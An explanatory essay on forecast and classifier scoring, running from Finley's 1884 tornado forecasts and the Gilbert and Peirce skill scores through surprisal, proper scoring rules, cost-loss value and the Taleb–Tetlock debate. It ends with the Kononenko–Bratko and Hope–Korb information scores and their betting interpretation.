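# Evaluations that count correct answers without weighing how surprising they were

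## What does accuracy leave out?

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, with each answer counting the same. Testers usually score an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Accuracy is easy to understand, but it does not depend on how hard the answers were to predict. If 98 of the 100 patients in a test set are healthy, a model that answers "healthy" every time scores 98% and never finds a sick patient. Researchers in several fields have therefore looked for scores that give more credit for correct answers that few people would have expected, and one of the earliest attempts came out of an argument about tornadoes.

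### Finley's forecasts

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day he marked each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours, and he later checked the outcomes against reports from some 800 stations. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pooled the results for March, April and May:

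| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley said "tornado" | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley said "no tornado" | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct "no tornado" calls) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" on every occasion would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. Someone signing only as "G" had already complained in a letter to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was Gilbert, though nobody has shown it. In his own article, which Halbert (2021) quotes at length in *Finley's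 Tornado Predictions*, Gilbert attributed the fault to lumping rare and frequent events together "without any system of weighting".

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs across all cases. For tornadoes in the table, it was 51 / 2,803, or 1.8%. A baseline is the probability that a simple reference gave the correct answer beforehand. With the base rate as the reference, the baseline was 1.8% when a tornado came and 98.2% when none did. The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster predicted, here 28 / 51 = 54.9%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which he predicted an event, here 72 / 2,752 = 2.6%.

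The 2.6% figure is easy to confuse with the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that came to nothing. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives that ratio as 72% for Finley. Both figures are correct, so a defender of Finley can quote the 2.6% even though people who took shelter after his warnings would usually have done so for nothing.

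Finley had real knowledge but lost to a forecaster with none because most of his tornado calls were wrong. Each time he said "tornado", he gained one correct answer on the always-no forecaster if a tornado came and lost one if it did not. He gained 28 and lost 72, which accounts for the whole gap of 44. A forecaster who wants high accuracy should therefore predict the rare outcome only when it is more likely than not. Finley's tornado calls came true 28% of the time, about 15 times the base rate, but calls with that success rate still lowered his score. The eight-hour forecasts for May were an exception. He made only ten tornado calls, eight of them correct, and beat the always-no forecaster by 98.6% to 97.5%.

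Finley could have improved his accuracy without learning anything more about tornadoes. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagined him tossing a coin after each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only if the coin landed heads. Discarding about half the forecasts this way cuts the number of correctly forecast tornadoes from 28 to 14 but raises accuracy from 96.6% to 97.4%.

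### Putting a number on surprise

Gilbert asked for a system of weighting, and information theory has a natural candidate in surprisal. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the baseline gave to what turned out true:

surprisal = −log₂(baseline probability of the true outcome)

Surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, one with a probability of a quarter has two, and an outcome that was certain has none. A correct tornado call has a surprisal of −log₂(0.0182), about 5.8 bits, and a correct "no tornado" call has −log₂(0.9818), about 0.03 bits. On this measure, one correct tornado call counts as much as roughly 220 correct "no tornado" calls, whereas Finley's percentage counts every correct call equally.

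Adding up the surprisal of the correct answers would put Finley well ahead of the always-no forecaster, with about 233 bits to 73. But the sum would not work as a score, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. A forecaster who predicted a tornado on all 2,803 occasions would catch all 51 and score about 295 bits. Scores built on surprisal have to penalize wrong answers too, and a later section shows how.

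The 1.8% is the frequency of tornadoes in the same months that Finley was forecasting, so nobody knew it in March 1884. The meteorologist Henry Clayton raised this objection in 1889 to Gilbert's method, which relied on the same frequencies, and wanted to use an earlier historical record instead. The choice matters, though not enormously. If an older record had put the chance of a tornado at 1%, a correct call would have been worth 6.6 bits, and at 4% it would have been worth 4.6, because each doubling of the baseline probability removes one bit.

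### The first repairs

Gilbert did not have surprisal. His first idea was to leave the 2,680 easy answers out of the count and divide the hits by all the cases in which a tornado was either forecast or seen: 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. He saw that luck could still inflate this. A forecaster who scattered 100 tornado calls at random over the 2,803 occasions would expect 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted those chance hits from the top and the bottom of the fraction and named the result the ratio of success:

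ratio of success = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + false alarms + misses − chance hits)

For Finley this is (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216. Stephenson uses the name "Gilbert skill score" for the 0.228, while other authors use it for the 0.216.

Later in 1884 the logician Charles Sanders Peirce offered a different repair in a two-page note, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that the forecaster puts some share of the questions to an infallible witness and the rest to an ignorant one, who answers at random. The share that goes to the infallible witness is the measure of success. Call that share *i*, and let *j* be how often the ignorant witness says "tornado". When a tornado does come, the forecaster calls it with probability *i* + (1 − *i*)*j*. When none comes, he calls one anyway with probability (1 − *i*)*j*. The difference between the two is *i*, which leaves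 a very simple formula:

Peirce's score = hit rate − false alarm rate

For Finley it gives 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His table is what one would expect from someone who was given the right answer 52% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, saying "tornado" in about one guess in 18.

The forecaster who always says "no tornado" gets zero on both scores. He has no hits and would get none by chance, because he never predicts a tornado, so Gilbert's fraction is 0 / 51. His hit rate and false alarm rate are both zero, so Peirce's difference is zero. A forecaster who always says "tornado" also gets zero on both, because his 51 hits are exactly the number expected by chance, and his hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%. Discarding half the warnings by coin toss no longer helps either. Stephenson found that it cuts Peirce's score from 0.523 to 0.261.

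These are real improvements, but the two scores for the same table, 0.216 and 0.523, are far apart because they treat false alarms differently. Suppose Finley had issued 144 false alarms instead of 72, with the same 28 hits. Gilbert's ratio would fall from 0.216 to 0.130, while Peirce's score would fall only from 0.523 to 0.497, because 144 is still a small fraction of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado.

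Data scientists still use Peirce's score, often under the name "informedness". Mollgaard, Lehmann and Mathiesen (2016), in *Correlations Between Human Mobility and Social Interaction Reveal General Activity Patterns*, tried to predict when 638 students would call, text, move about or meet one another. Calls occurred in only 2.7% of the 15-minute intervals, so always predicting "no activity" would have been highly accurate. They used informedness instead, and showed that it is maximized by predicting an event whenever its probability is above the base rate. For Finley, that would have meant warning whenever the chance of a tornado exceeded 1.8%, whereas maximizing accuracy would have meant warning only when it exceeded 50%. Neither threshold takes into account the harm done by a missed tornado or a needless alarm, which ought to determine when to warn people.

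Some participants in the original dispute doubted that any correction would be enough. The mathematician Myrick Doolittle corrected Finley's accuracy for chance successes on both outcomes, got 0.355, and said that he claimed no scientific value for the result. Wladimir Köppen, in Germany, thought that no single number could express the worth of a set of forecasts, and preferred to print the table. They had reason to doubt it, because a table like Finley's takes three numbers to describe once the total is fixed, so any single-number score loses information. A ranking still requires a single number, so it is useful to know which information that number leaves out.

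### Surprising compared with what?

So far the reference has been the base rate, which is crude. In 1887 Henry Hazen, another participant in the dispute, distinguished between the chance of a tornado on any day of the year and the chance on the 50 or so days when tornadoes are very likely. Suppose the chance on one of those days is 25%. A correct tornado forecast then has a surprisal of 2 bits, compared with 5.8 bits under the base rate for the whole season. Using the base rate therefore gives the forecaster 3.8 bits of credit for noticing what kind of day it was, which may have been obvious to everybody.

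Clayton argued in 1891 that a forecast should get credit only for what it adds to the information that "the average man" already gets from the look of the sky. His baseline is a consensus, meaning what people expect after seeing the evidence available to everyone. Today we can estimate a consensus by averaging many forecasters' probabilities or by looking at a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The contract's price serves as a rough probability. A forecaster who correctly predicts an event that the market already puts at 90% scores 0.15 bits, however rare such events are in general.

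An answer can also be surprising relative to what a reference model predicted. Meteorologists have long used very simple reference models. *Forecast verification*, a site that meteorologists maintain, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, and one of its standard references is persistence, the rule that conditions will stay as they are. For an AI system, the reference can be an older or smaller model. If an older model gave the correct answer a probability of 5%, a new model that gets it right scores 4.3 bits. This is evidence of progress over the older model, but it wouldn't necessarily impress a person, because the older model may have been weak on questions that people find easy.

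The later sections use all three baselines, which often give different results. For example, a correct prediction can be a large improvement on the base rate but almost no improvement on the market.

### Scoring probabilities

Finley had to say yes or no. A forecaster who can say "28%" gives more information, and the scores for such forecasts are different.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a tornado a 28% chance, another gives it 2%, and a tornado comes, they score (0.28 − 1)² = 0.52 and (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96. If no tornado comes, they score 0.08 and 0.0004. A long run of days without tornadoes produces a very low average, and *Forecast verification* warns that the rarer an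 event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. Stating 0% on all of Finley's occasions would have averaged 0.018, which looks close to perfect.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. In base 2, when the tornado comes, the forecaster who said 28% scores −1.8 and the one who said 2% scores −5.6. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. The worst Brier score for one forecast is 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gave a tornado a 0% chance scores minus infinity when one arrives, and no number of days without tornadoes can make up for it. Surprisal is the baseline's log score with the sign reversed.

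Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster says "30%" on 100 occasions and the event follows on about 30 of them, those forecasts are calibrated. In hindsight, Finley's two answers would have been calibrated if he had written "28%" for "tornado" and "0.9%" for "no tornado". A constant forecast of 1.8% would also have been calibrated, but it wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to take shelter. Finley's forecasts, converted to these probabilities, have a Brier score of 0.0153, which is 14% better than the constant forecast's 0.0179. This modest improvement reflects knowledge that his 96.6% accuracy did not show.

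A proper scoring rule is a score for probabilities under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected result. The Brier and log scores are both proper. If a forecaster believes the chance of a tornado is 28% and says so, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.28 × 0.72² + 0.72 × 0.28² = 0.20. Saying 0% would give her 0.28 and saying 50% would give her 0.25, so she does best by being honest. A rule that used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it would not be proper, because her honest answer would have an expected penalty of 0.40 and an answer of 0% only 0.28. She would do best to report no risk. Accuracy gives her no such reason to lie, but it also gives her no reason to be precise, because once a tester turns every probability below 50% into a "no", forecasts of 28% and 1% get the same score.

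## Why should a surprising correct answer count for more?

A surprising correct answer may deserve extra credit because it is stronger evidence that the forecaster knows something, or because it is more useful to the people who act on it. These two reasons can lead to different scores, for example when a forecaster shows remarkable skill on a question that matters to nobody.

### Evidence of skill

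Suppose a new forecaster has either Finley's skill or none, and we want to work out which from his results. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence is its likelihood, as Hawthorne explains in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. Evidence supports the hypothesis that made it more likely, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly:

likelihood ratio = probability of the outcome if he has skill / probability of the outcome if he has none

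With Finley's skill, a tornado follows 28% of his tornado calls. With no skill, his calls have nothing to do with the weather, so a tornado follows only 1.8% of them, which is the base rate. The ratio is 0.28 / 0.018, or about 15. The same calculation works for every combination of call and outcome:

| Call | Outcome | Probability with Finley's skill | Probability with no skill | Likelihood ratio | Evidence for skill (bits) |
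|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tornado" | Tornado | 28% | 1.8% | 15.4 | +3.94 |
| "Tornado" | No tornado | 72% | 98.2% | 0.73 | −0.45 |
| "No tornado" | No tornado | 99.1% | 98.2% | 1.01 | +0.014 |
| "No tornado" | Tornado | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.47 | −1.10 |

If the forecasts are independent, their ratios multiply, so the base-2 logarithms in the last column can be added. One correct tornado call provides as much evidence as roughly 280 correct "no tornado" calls.

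Surprisal, which depends only on how unlikely the outcome was, gave a figure of about 220 for the same comparison. The likelihood ratio also depends on how strongly a skilled forecaster would have expected the outcome. If Finley's tornado calls had always come true, each would have had a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.018, or about 55, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the full surprisal of 5.8 bits.

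As with surprisal, wrong calls have to count too. The forecaster who always says "tornado" gains 201 bits from his hits but loses 1,231 from his false alarms. Nine false alarms are enough to cancel one hit. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that predicting calamity every time becomes a good strategy if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe. Finley gains 148 bits from his correct calls and loses 57 from his wrong ones, for a net gain of 91. That total somewhat overstates the evidence for his skill, because tornadoes come in outbreaks and the 28% comes from the same record being tested, but luck is still not a plausible explanation.

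A single correct call is much weaker evidence of skill. If 1,000 forecasters each made one tornado call, and ten of them had Finley's skill, about three of the skilled ones would be right, and so would about 18 of the 990 with no skill. A forecaster picked at random from those who were right would have only a 13% chance of being skilled. The likelihood ratio is 15, but it multiplies prior odds of only 1 to 99.

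In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), Denrell describes research on market forecasters in which those the public saw as sages had made contrarian predictions that came true once or twice. They were wrong more often than not, and the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. The sages' high error rate doesn't prove they lacked skill, since Finley's tornado predictions were wrong 72% of the time. To tell whether a contrarian has skill, we need all of their predictions and the baseline for each.

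### The rarity principle

Philosophers of science have a general version of this argument. Suppose a theory implies that a certain event will happen, and the event does happen. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives:

new probability of the theory = old probability of the theory / prior probability of the event

Correctly predicting an event that had a 50% chance anyway doubles a theory's probability, while correctly predicting one that had a 2% chance multiplies it by 50. This is the rarity principle, which Paul Horwich defended in 1982 and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach in 1989.

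Horwich also applied this reasoning to an old puzzle. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe should confirm that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. Horwich answered that picking a non-black object and finding that it isn't a raven does confirm the claim, but only slightly, whereas picking a raven and finding that it is black confirms it far more. Nearly every non-black object would be something other than a raven anyway, just as nearly every one of Finley's forecast periods would pass without a tornado.

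Karl Popper set a stricter standard in *Science as Falsification*: "Confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions." He called a prediction risky if we would have expected it to fail without the theory. By that standard, Finley's 2,680 correct "no tornado" calls don't count, but measured by likelihood ratios, they add up to 38 bits, about a quarter of the evidence in his favor. The Bayesian measure seems better here, because knowing when a tornado will not come is part of a forecaster's skill.

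In 2002 two psychologists at the University of California, San Diego, tested whether ordinary people follow the principle. They asked 105 students to imagine two classmates who each predict the height of the next person through the door. One predicts "under 6 feet 8 inches", the other "over 6 feet 8 inches", and the person turns out to be 6 feet 7. 56% of the students said the classmate who was wrong was the better predictor. Among students who also had to explain their choice, almost 40% chose that classmate. When the psychologists changed the heights to 5 feet 8 and 5 feet 7, so that neither prediction was bold, few students preferred the classmate who was wrong.

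A second experiment, with 113 students, replaced the classmates with two theories of earthquakes. One theory predicted a quake above magnitude 6.0, in a place where only one quake in 1,000 is that large, and the other predicted a quake below 6.0. The actual magnitude was 5.9. Again, 54% thought the wrong theory more likely to be true, compared with 43% when students had to give an explanation.

The psychologists argued that this could be rational. A forecaster who predicts a quake above 6.0 probably expects something close to 6.0 and may allow a fair chance of 5.9. A forecaster who predicts a quake below 6.0 may be thinking of the usual small tremors and give 5.9 hardly any chance. The argument depends on people taking the bold prediction to be less confident. In a third experiment, with 126 participants, 52% thought the "under 6 feet 8" classmate was more confident and only 17% chose the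 other classmate.

These results show that people care about rarity, but not that they weigh it correctly, and the psychologists did not claim they do. The defense also applies only when answers fall on a scale and a wrong one can be close to correct. Finley's table has no near misses. A false alarm there is evidence against skill, while a correct "no tornado" is weak evidence of skill.

Surprise is a disadvantage for anyone making a claim that is hard to check. Evans, Petroff and King (2026) argue in *Advancing science by designing for surprise* that a paper that confirms what its readers already believe teaches them little, but that a surprising finding needs more evidence before anyone should accept it. People can usually tell whether a tornado occurred, whereas a surprising experimental result may be a mistake.

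### Value to the person who acts

Forecasters also work for people who have decisions to make. The standard way to calculate what a forecast is worth to them is the cost-loss model. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss L. If the event has probability p, going unprotected has an expected cost of p × L, so the rule is:

act when p > C / L

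In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) work this out for Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, answering his cry costs them $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep at $200 each, ignoring it risks $600. The ratio of cost to potential loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his warnings could then be false alarms, and the villagers would still be right to run. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give users of weather forecasts the same rule.

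The model also gives a value for Finley's forecasts. Suppose an unprotected tornado causes a loss of one unit, and protection costs a tenth of a unit and prevents the whole loss. People who never protect themselves lose 51 units, and people who always do spend 280. Those who follow Finley spend 10 on his 100 warnings and lose 23 to the tornadoes he missed, or 33 in total. His forecasts therefore save them 18 units compared with never protecting themselves, even though always forecasting "no tornado" would be more accurate and save nothing. Finley's forecasts would help anyone whose cost-loss ratio lies between 0.9% and 28%.

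Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition for warnings to be better than doing nothing. With r for the cost-loss ratio and s for the base rate, it is:

hit rate / false alarm rate > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s]

If an event happens on one day in 30 and the cost-loss ratio is 0.1, the hit rate must be more than 3.2 times the false alarm rate. The required ratio is higher for rarer events.

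That condition concerns the average loss, but some people care more about avoiding a ruinous month. In Stephenson's example, a system of fixed skill produces the lowest average loss at a false alarm rate of 8%, where it catches a little under half of the events. To minimize losses in the worst months, it needs a false alarm rate of 23%, where it catches about three quarters of the events. Different users therefore need different warning thresholds for the same forecasting system.

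Users may also ignore more warnings as more of them prove false, an effect Roulston and Smith modeled. Their simplest version assumes that the share of people who respond equals the threshold probability at which the forecaster warns. The best threshold for a very cheap precaution is then about 58%. The UK Met Office was using about 60% at the time for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be far too high if everyone obeyed.

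In this model, a more surprising forecast isn't always more valuable, because a forecast has value only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose there really is a wolf. A boy who raises the villagers' estimate from 30% to 90% gives them 1.6 bits of information, but they would have run to help at 30% anyway. Raising it from 9% to 11% gives them only 0.3 bits, but it makes them run when they otherwise would not have.

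The value of a correct answer also depends on the stakes. Someone who correctly names the winning ticket in a raffle of 1,000 scores about 10 bits, even if the prize is trivial. A chatbot's warning against mixing bleach with ammonia scores almost nothing, because nearly any reference model would give the same answer, yet it could save the life of a user who didn't know. The baseline comes from the reference model's predictions, which may be much better than the user's own.

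### When the size of the loss is unknown

The cost-loss rule treats the loss as a known amount. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, argues that this is a serious error for wars, pandemics and market crashes. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, ran forecasting tournaments that used the Brier score and identified unusually accurate "superforecasters". Their joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), distinguishes yes-or-no predictions from exposures, whose payoffs vary with the size of the event. They have since disagreed about its implications.

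Taleb's basic example is a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. If there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, the market loses 2.3% on average, so the bet makes sense. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb also considers a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price move, and predicts that the average move over a week will be below 1. If five days have moves of 1 and two have none, the fund gains 2. If six days have no move and one has a move of 5, the fund loses 18, even though the average move is 0.71 in both weeks and the prediction is right each time. He also cites Morgan Stanley, which arranged in 2007 to profit from a mild fall in property prices. It correctly predicted a fall but lost $10 billion because the fall was too large.

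The mathematics depends on how common very large losses are. Let P be the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold K. Multiplying P by K counts every such loss as if it were exactly K. Under a bell curve this is nearly harmless: at a threshold that losses exceed 1% of the time, the true figure is only about 15% higher. For a fat-tailed quantity, one whose extreme values dominate the average, the correct formula far out in the tail is:

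expected loss from events above K = P × K × α / (α − 1)

Here α, the tail index, is lower when extreme values are more common, and it must be above 1 for the formula to work. The "80/20" distribution of wealth has an α of about 1.16, which makes the last factor about 7. Suppose a flood barrier costs $60, and there is a 2% chance of a flood that does at least $600 of damage. Treating the damage as exactly $600 gives an expected loss of $12, which is less than the price of the barrier. If damage follows the 80/20 pattern, the expected loss is about $87 and the barrier is worth building. The probability forecast is 2% in both cases, so it would get the same Brier score for the same outcome.

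*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) put α below 1 for pandemic deaths, where the formula has no finite answer, and called superforecasting a "masquerade". *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replied that the tournaments were never meant to measure such risks. US intelligence agencies wanted better probabilities on questions that would resolve soon, and question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 of these questions, the superforecasting program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of a control group, rival teams and a prediction market of analysts with classified information.

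Tetlock and colleagues also argued that improving probability estimates is compatible with preparing for extremes. In their illustration, superforecasters can catch half of all events with a false alarm rate of 16%, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Policymakers can then choose how many false alarms to accept, and can be as cautious as Taleb wants. Even caution requires some judgment of probability, since otherwise anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops or a particle collider could veto the technology.

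In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues denied that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary, and asked what practical difference it makes to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Under the cost-loss model, the refinement matters only to people whose cost-loss ratio lies between 15% and 17%, and there may be very few of them. But Tetlock's own example was a president who raises his estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, which would change the decision on every precaution whose ratio falls in that much wider range.

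Taleb is right that a yes-or-no score cannot measure severity, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that forecasting the death toll of a great war would take different methods, which forecast the whole range of outcomes. They also concede that their training may stop helping once events are rare enough, and that nobody knows how rare that is. Testing this would be hard. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper on AI forecasting, quotes a 2013 passage in which Taleb and Tetlock agreed that nobody had worked out how to run a forecasting tournament for probabilities below 1%, and that the results might take centuries.

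## How can a score measure the information in an answer?

Adding up the surprisal of Finley's correct calls credited his hits but did not penalize his false alarms. A usable score has to credit hits and penalize false alarms. Kononenko and Bratko (1991), in *Information-Based Evaluation Criterion for Classifier's Performance*, proposed an early one for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as diagnoses. They wanted to stop a "completely uninformed classifier" from scoring well just because one class is common.

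### The 1991 score

The score depends on the class that turns out to be true. Let b be that class's baseline, which here is its base rate, and let r be the probability that the classifier gave it. If r is at least as high as b, the answer was useful:

score for a useful answer = log₂(r / b)

If r is lower than b, the answer was misleading. The classifier has raised the probability that the true class is *not* the answer from 1 − b to 1 − r, and it loses the corresponding number of bits:

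score for a misleading answer = −log₂((1 − r) / (1 − b))

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the classifier gives one patient a 40% chance of having it. If she is sick, r is 0.4 and b is 0.1, so the classifier earns log₂(4), or 2 bits. If she is healthy, the true class is "healthy", so r is 0.6 and b is 0.9. The answer was misleading, so the classifier loses log₂(0.4 / 0.1), or 2 bits.

A less accurate classifier can have a higher information score than a more accurate one. Suppose a classifier that predicts whether breast cancer will return is right 77% of the time but averages only 0.07 bits per answer. If the larger class makes up 80% of cases, always choosing that class would be more accurate. Suppose another classifier, which predicts where in the body a cancer started, is right only 44% of the time but averages 1.38 bits per answer. With 22 equally common sites, a random guess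 would be right less than 5% of the time.

### Why honest warnings lose

Prior probabilities still influence Kononenko and Bratko's information score when there are two classes, although its entry in OpenML's online catalogue of machine-learning measures, *kononenko bratko information score*, describes it as eliminating that influence. The score also gives forecasters an incentive to report probabilities they don't believe.

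Take a forecast r for the disease that is above the baseline b. If the patient is sick, the forecaster earns log₂(r / b). If the patient is healthy, the second formula applies, with 1 − r and 1 − b in place of r and b, and the forecaster loses exactly log₂(r / b). If she truly believes that the chance of disease is q, she expects:

expected score = q × log₂(r / b) − (1 − q) × log₂(r / b) = (2q − 1) × log₂(r / b)

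When q is below one half, 2q − 1 is negative, so every report above the baseline loses on average. A doctor who believes that her patient has a 40% chance of disease, four times the baseline of 10%, expects to score (0.8 − 1) × 2 = −0.4 bits if she reports 40%. If she reports zero instead, she expects 0.2 × log₂(1 / 0.9), or about +0.03 bits, so she does better on average by reporting no risk than by reporting what she believes.

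Her best report is 100% when her belief is above 50% and 0% when it is below, which is also the strategy that maximizes accuracy. Finley would have scored badly for the same reason as before. With his two answers written as 28% and 0.9%, his season scores −136 bits, while a forecaster who always gives tornadoes a 0% chance scores +72 bits.

The flaw also affects how to read the scores of the two imagined cancer classifiers. In the breast cancer example, always naming the larger class with complete confidence would score 0.19 bits per patient without any medical knowledge, more than the classifier's 0.07. With 22 equally common tumour sites, a wrong answer would lose at most 0.07 bits and a right one could gain 4.5, so naming a site at random with complete confidence would score 0.14 bits on average. The tumour classifier's 1.38 bits is far above that, so its answers would probably contain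 much more information, but neither classifier's score is an accurate measure of how much.

Hope and Korb (2004), in *A Bayesian Metric for Evaluating Machine Learning Algorithms*, faulted the requirement that a fully confident answer should gain as much when right as it loses when wrong. In information theory the two can't cancel out, because a correct answer can gain at most the surprisal of the outcome, which is finite, while the penalty for calling that outcome impossible is infinite.

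### The repair

The remedy is to use the first formula for every answer, whether it was useful or misleading:

information score = log₂(r / b)

Here r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and b is the baseline probability of that outcome. The score is the baseline's surprisal minus the forecaster's. If the doctor says 40% and her patient is sick, the baseline's surprisal is 3.3 bits and hers is 1.3, so she earns 2 bits as before. If the patient is healthy, her score is log₂(0.6 / 0.9), so she loses 0.58 bits instead of 2.

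To see that the score is proper, write out what she expects when her belief is q and her report is r:

expected score = q × log₂(r / b) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − r) / (1 − b))

The baseline doesn't depend on her report, so it shifts the total without affecting which report is best. As r rises, the expected score changes in proportion to q / r − (1 − q) / (1 − r). This is positive while r is below q, zero when r equals q and negative after that, so the honest report is the best one. For a belief of 40% and a baseline of 10%, the two scores compare as follows:

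| Reported chance of disease | Expected 1991 score (bits) | Expected information score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.03 | minus infinity |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| 40% (honest) | −0.40 | +0.45 |
| 70% | −0.56 | +0.17 |
| 100% | −0.66 | minus infinity |

An honest forecaster whose beliefs are correct never has a negative expected score. Her expected score is zero if her probabilities match the baseline's and grows as they move further from it. This expected score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her probabilities and the baseline's.

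Finley's season now scores +91 bits. This equals the evidence for his skill in the previous section, because the likelihood ratios there also divided the probability of each outcome, given his call, by its base rate.

Bits from successive improvements also add up. *Information scoring*, an introduction written for players of a calibration game, describes a party host who draws a winner from 12 names in a hat, three of which belong to Canadian men. A guest who learns that the winner is a man raises their estimate of the chance that he is Canadian from 25% to 50%. Another guest, who also learns that the winner isn't Frank, an American, raises theirs to 60%. If the winner is a Canadian man, the first guest gains one bit and the second gains 1.26. The difference, 0.26 bits, is what the second guest would score with the first as the baseline. In the same way, a forecaster's gain over the base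 rate is the market's gain over the base rate plus the forecaster's gain over the market.

### From Good to Hope and Korb

The log-ratio score developed from a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. As Hope and Korb describe it, Good's score for a yes-or-no question was 1 + log₂ of the probability given to what happened. This equals log₂(r / b) with the baseline b fixed at one half, so a forecaster who says 50% gets zero.

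That is a reasonable baseline for an even sporting contest. Monash University in Australia has run a football tipping competition on this principle since 1995. Dowe, Farr and colleagues (1996) set out its connection with gambling in *Information-theoretic football tipping*. Giving a team a 70% chance scores 0.49 if the team wins and −0.74 if it loses, by the formula in Matter of Stats' *Is That A Good Probability Score?*

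A fixed baseline of one half works badly when one outcome is much more common than the other. Hope and Korb imagined a lazy expert who examines nobody and reports that each patient is healthy with 90% confidence, in a population where 10% are sick. Good's score gives him an average of 0.53 bits per patient. Dividing his probabilities by the actual base rates instead of one half gives him zero, because his reports add no information to those rates.

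Accounts of Good's paper differ on this point. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (Williamson, Almond and Mislevy, 2000) describes his score as including a constant that prevents an expert from gaining in the long run by repeating the average frequency. By that account, Good had already dealt with the lazy expert. But a single constant gives a correct "sick" the same score as a correct "healthy" stated with the same probability, whereas dividing by each outcome's own baseline gives the rarer one a higher score.

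The first version of Hope and Korb's score, in *Bayesian information reward* (2002), often ranked programs differently than accuracy did, but David Dowe pointed out that it did not give the highest reward for perfect calibration. They replaced it in 2004. For every class, the new version compares the probability that the class is true, or that it is false, with the baseline by taking the log of their ratio. It then averages the results. With two classes, this equals log₂(r / b).

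With more than two classes, Hope and Korb's average also depends on how a forecaster distributes the remaining probability. Suppose three classes are equally common, and two forecasters each give 50% to the true one. The first puts the other 50% on a single wrong class, and the second splits it evenly between the two wrong classes. The simple log ratio gives both forecasters 0.58 bits. Hope and Korb's average gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.31, because the first was more confident in a particular wrong class. Both rules are proper, so the choice between them depends on whether that difference matters to the user.

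Hope and Korb tested their score on four learning programs, using artificial data. On the hardest type of data, with only 50 training examples, the programs averaged between −0.28 and −0.01, so repeating the base rates would have scored higher. The program closest to zero could produce a model in which nothing in the data predicted the answer, while the other three treated everything in the data as a predictor. After 5,000 examples, all four scored above zero.

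### Betting at fair odds

The information score has a simple meaning in gambling. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds according to the baseline, so that a dollar bet on an outcome with probability b returns 1 / b dollars if it happens. The doctor bets all her money in proportion to her probabilities, with 40% on "sick" and 60% on "healthy". If the patient is sick, the doctor gets back 0.4 × 10 = 4 times what she had. If the patient is healthy, she gets back 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds of it. In general, the bet multiplies her money by r / b, so her score in bits is the number of times her money doubles.

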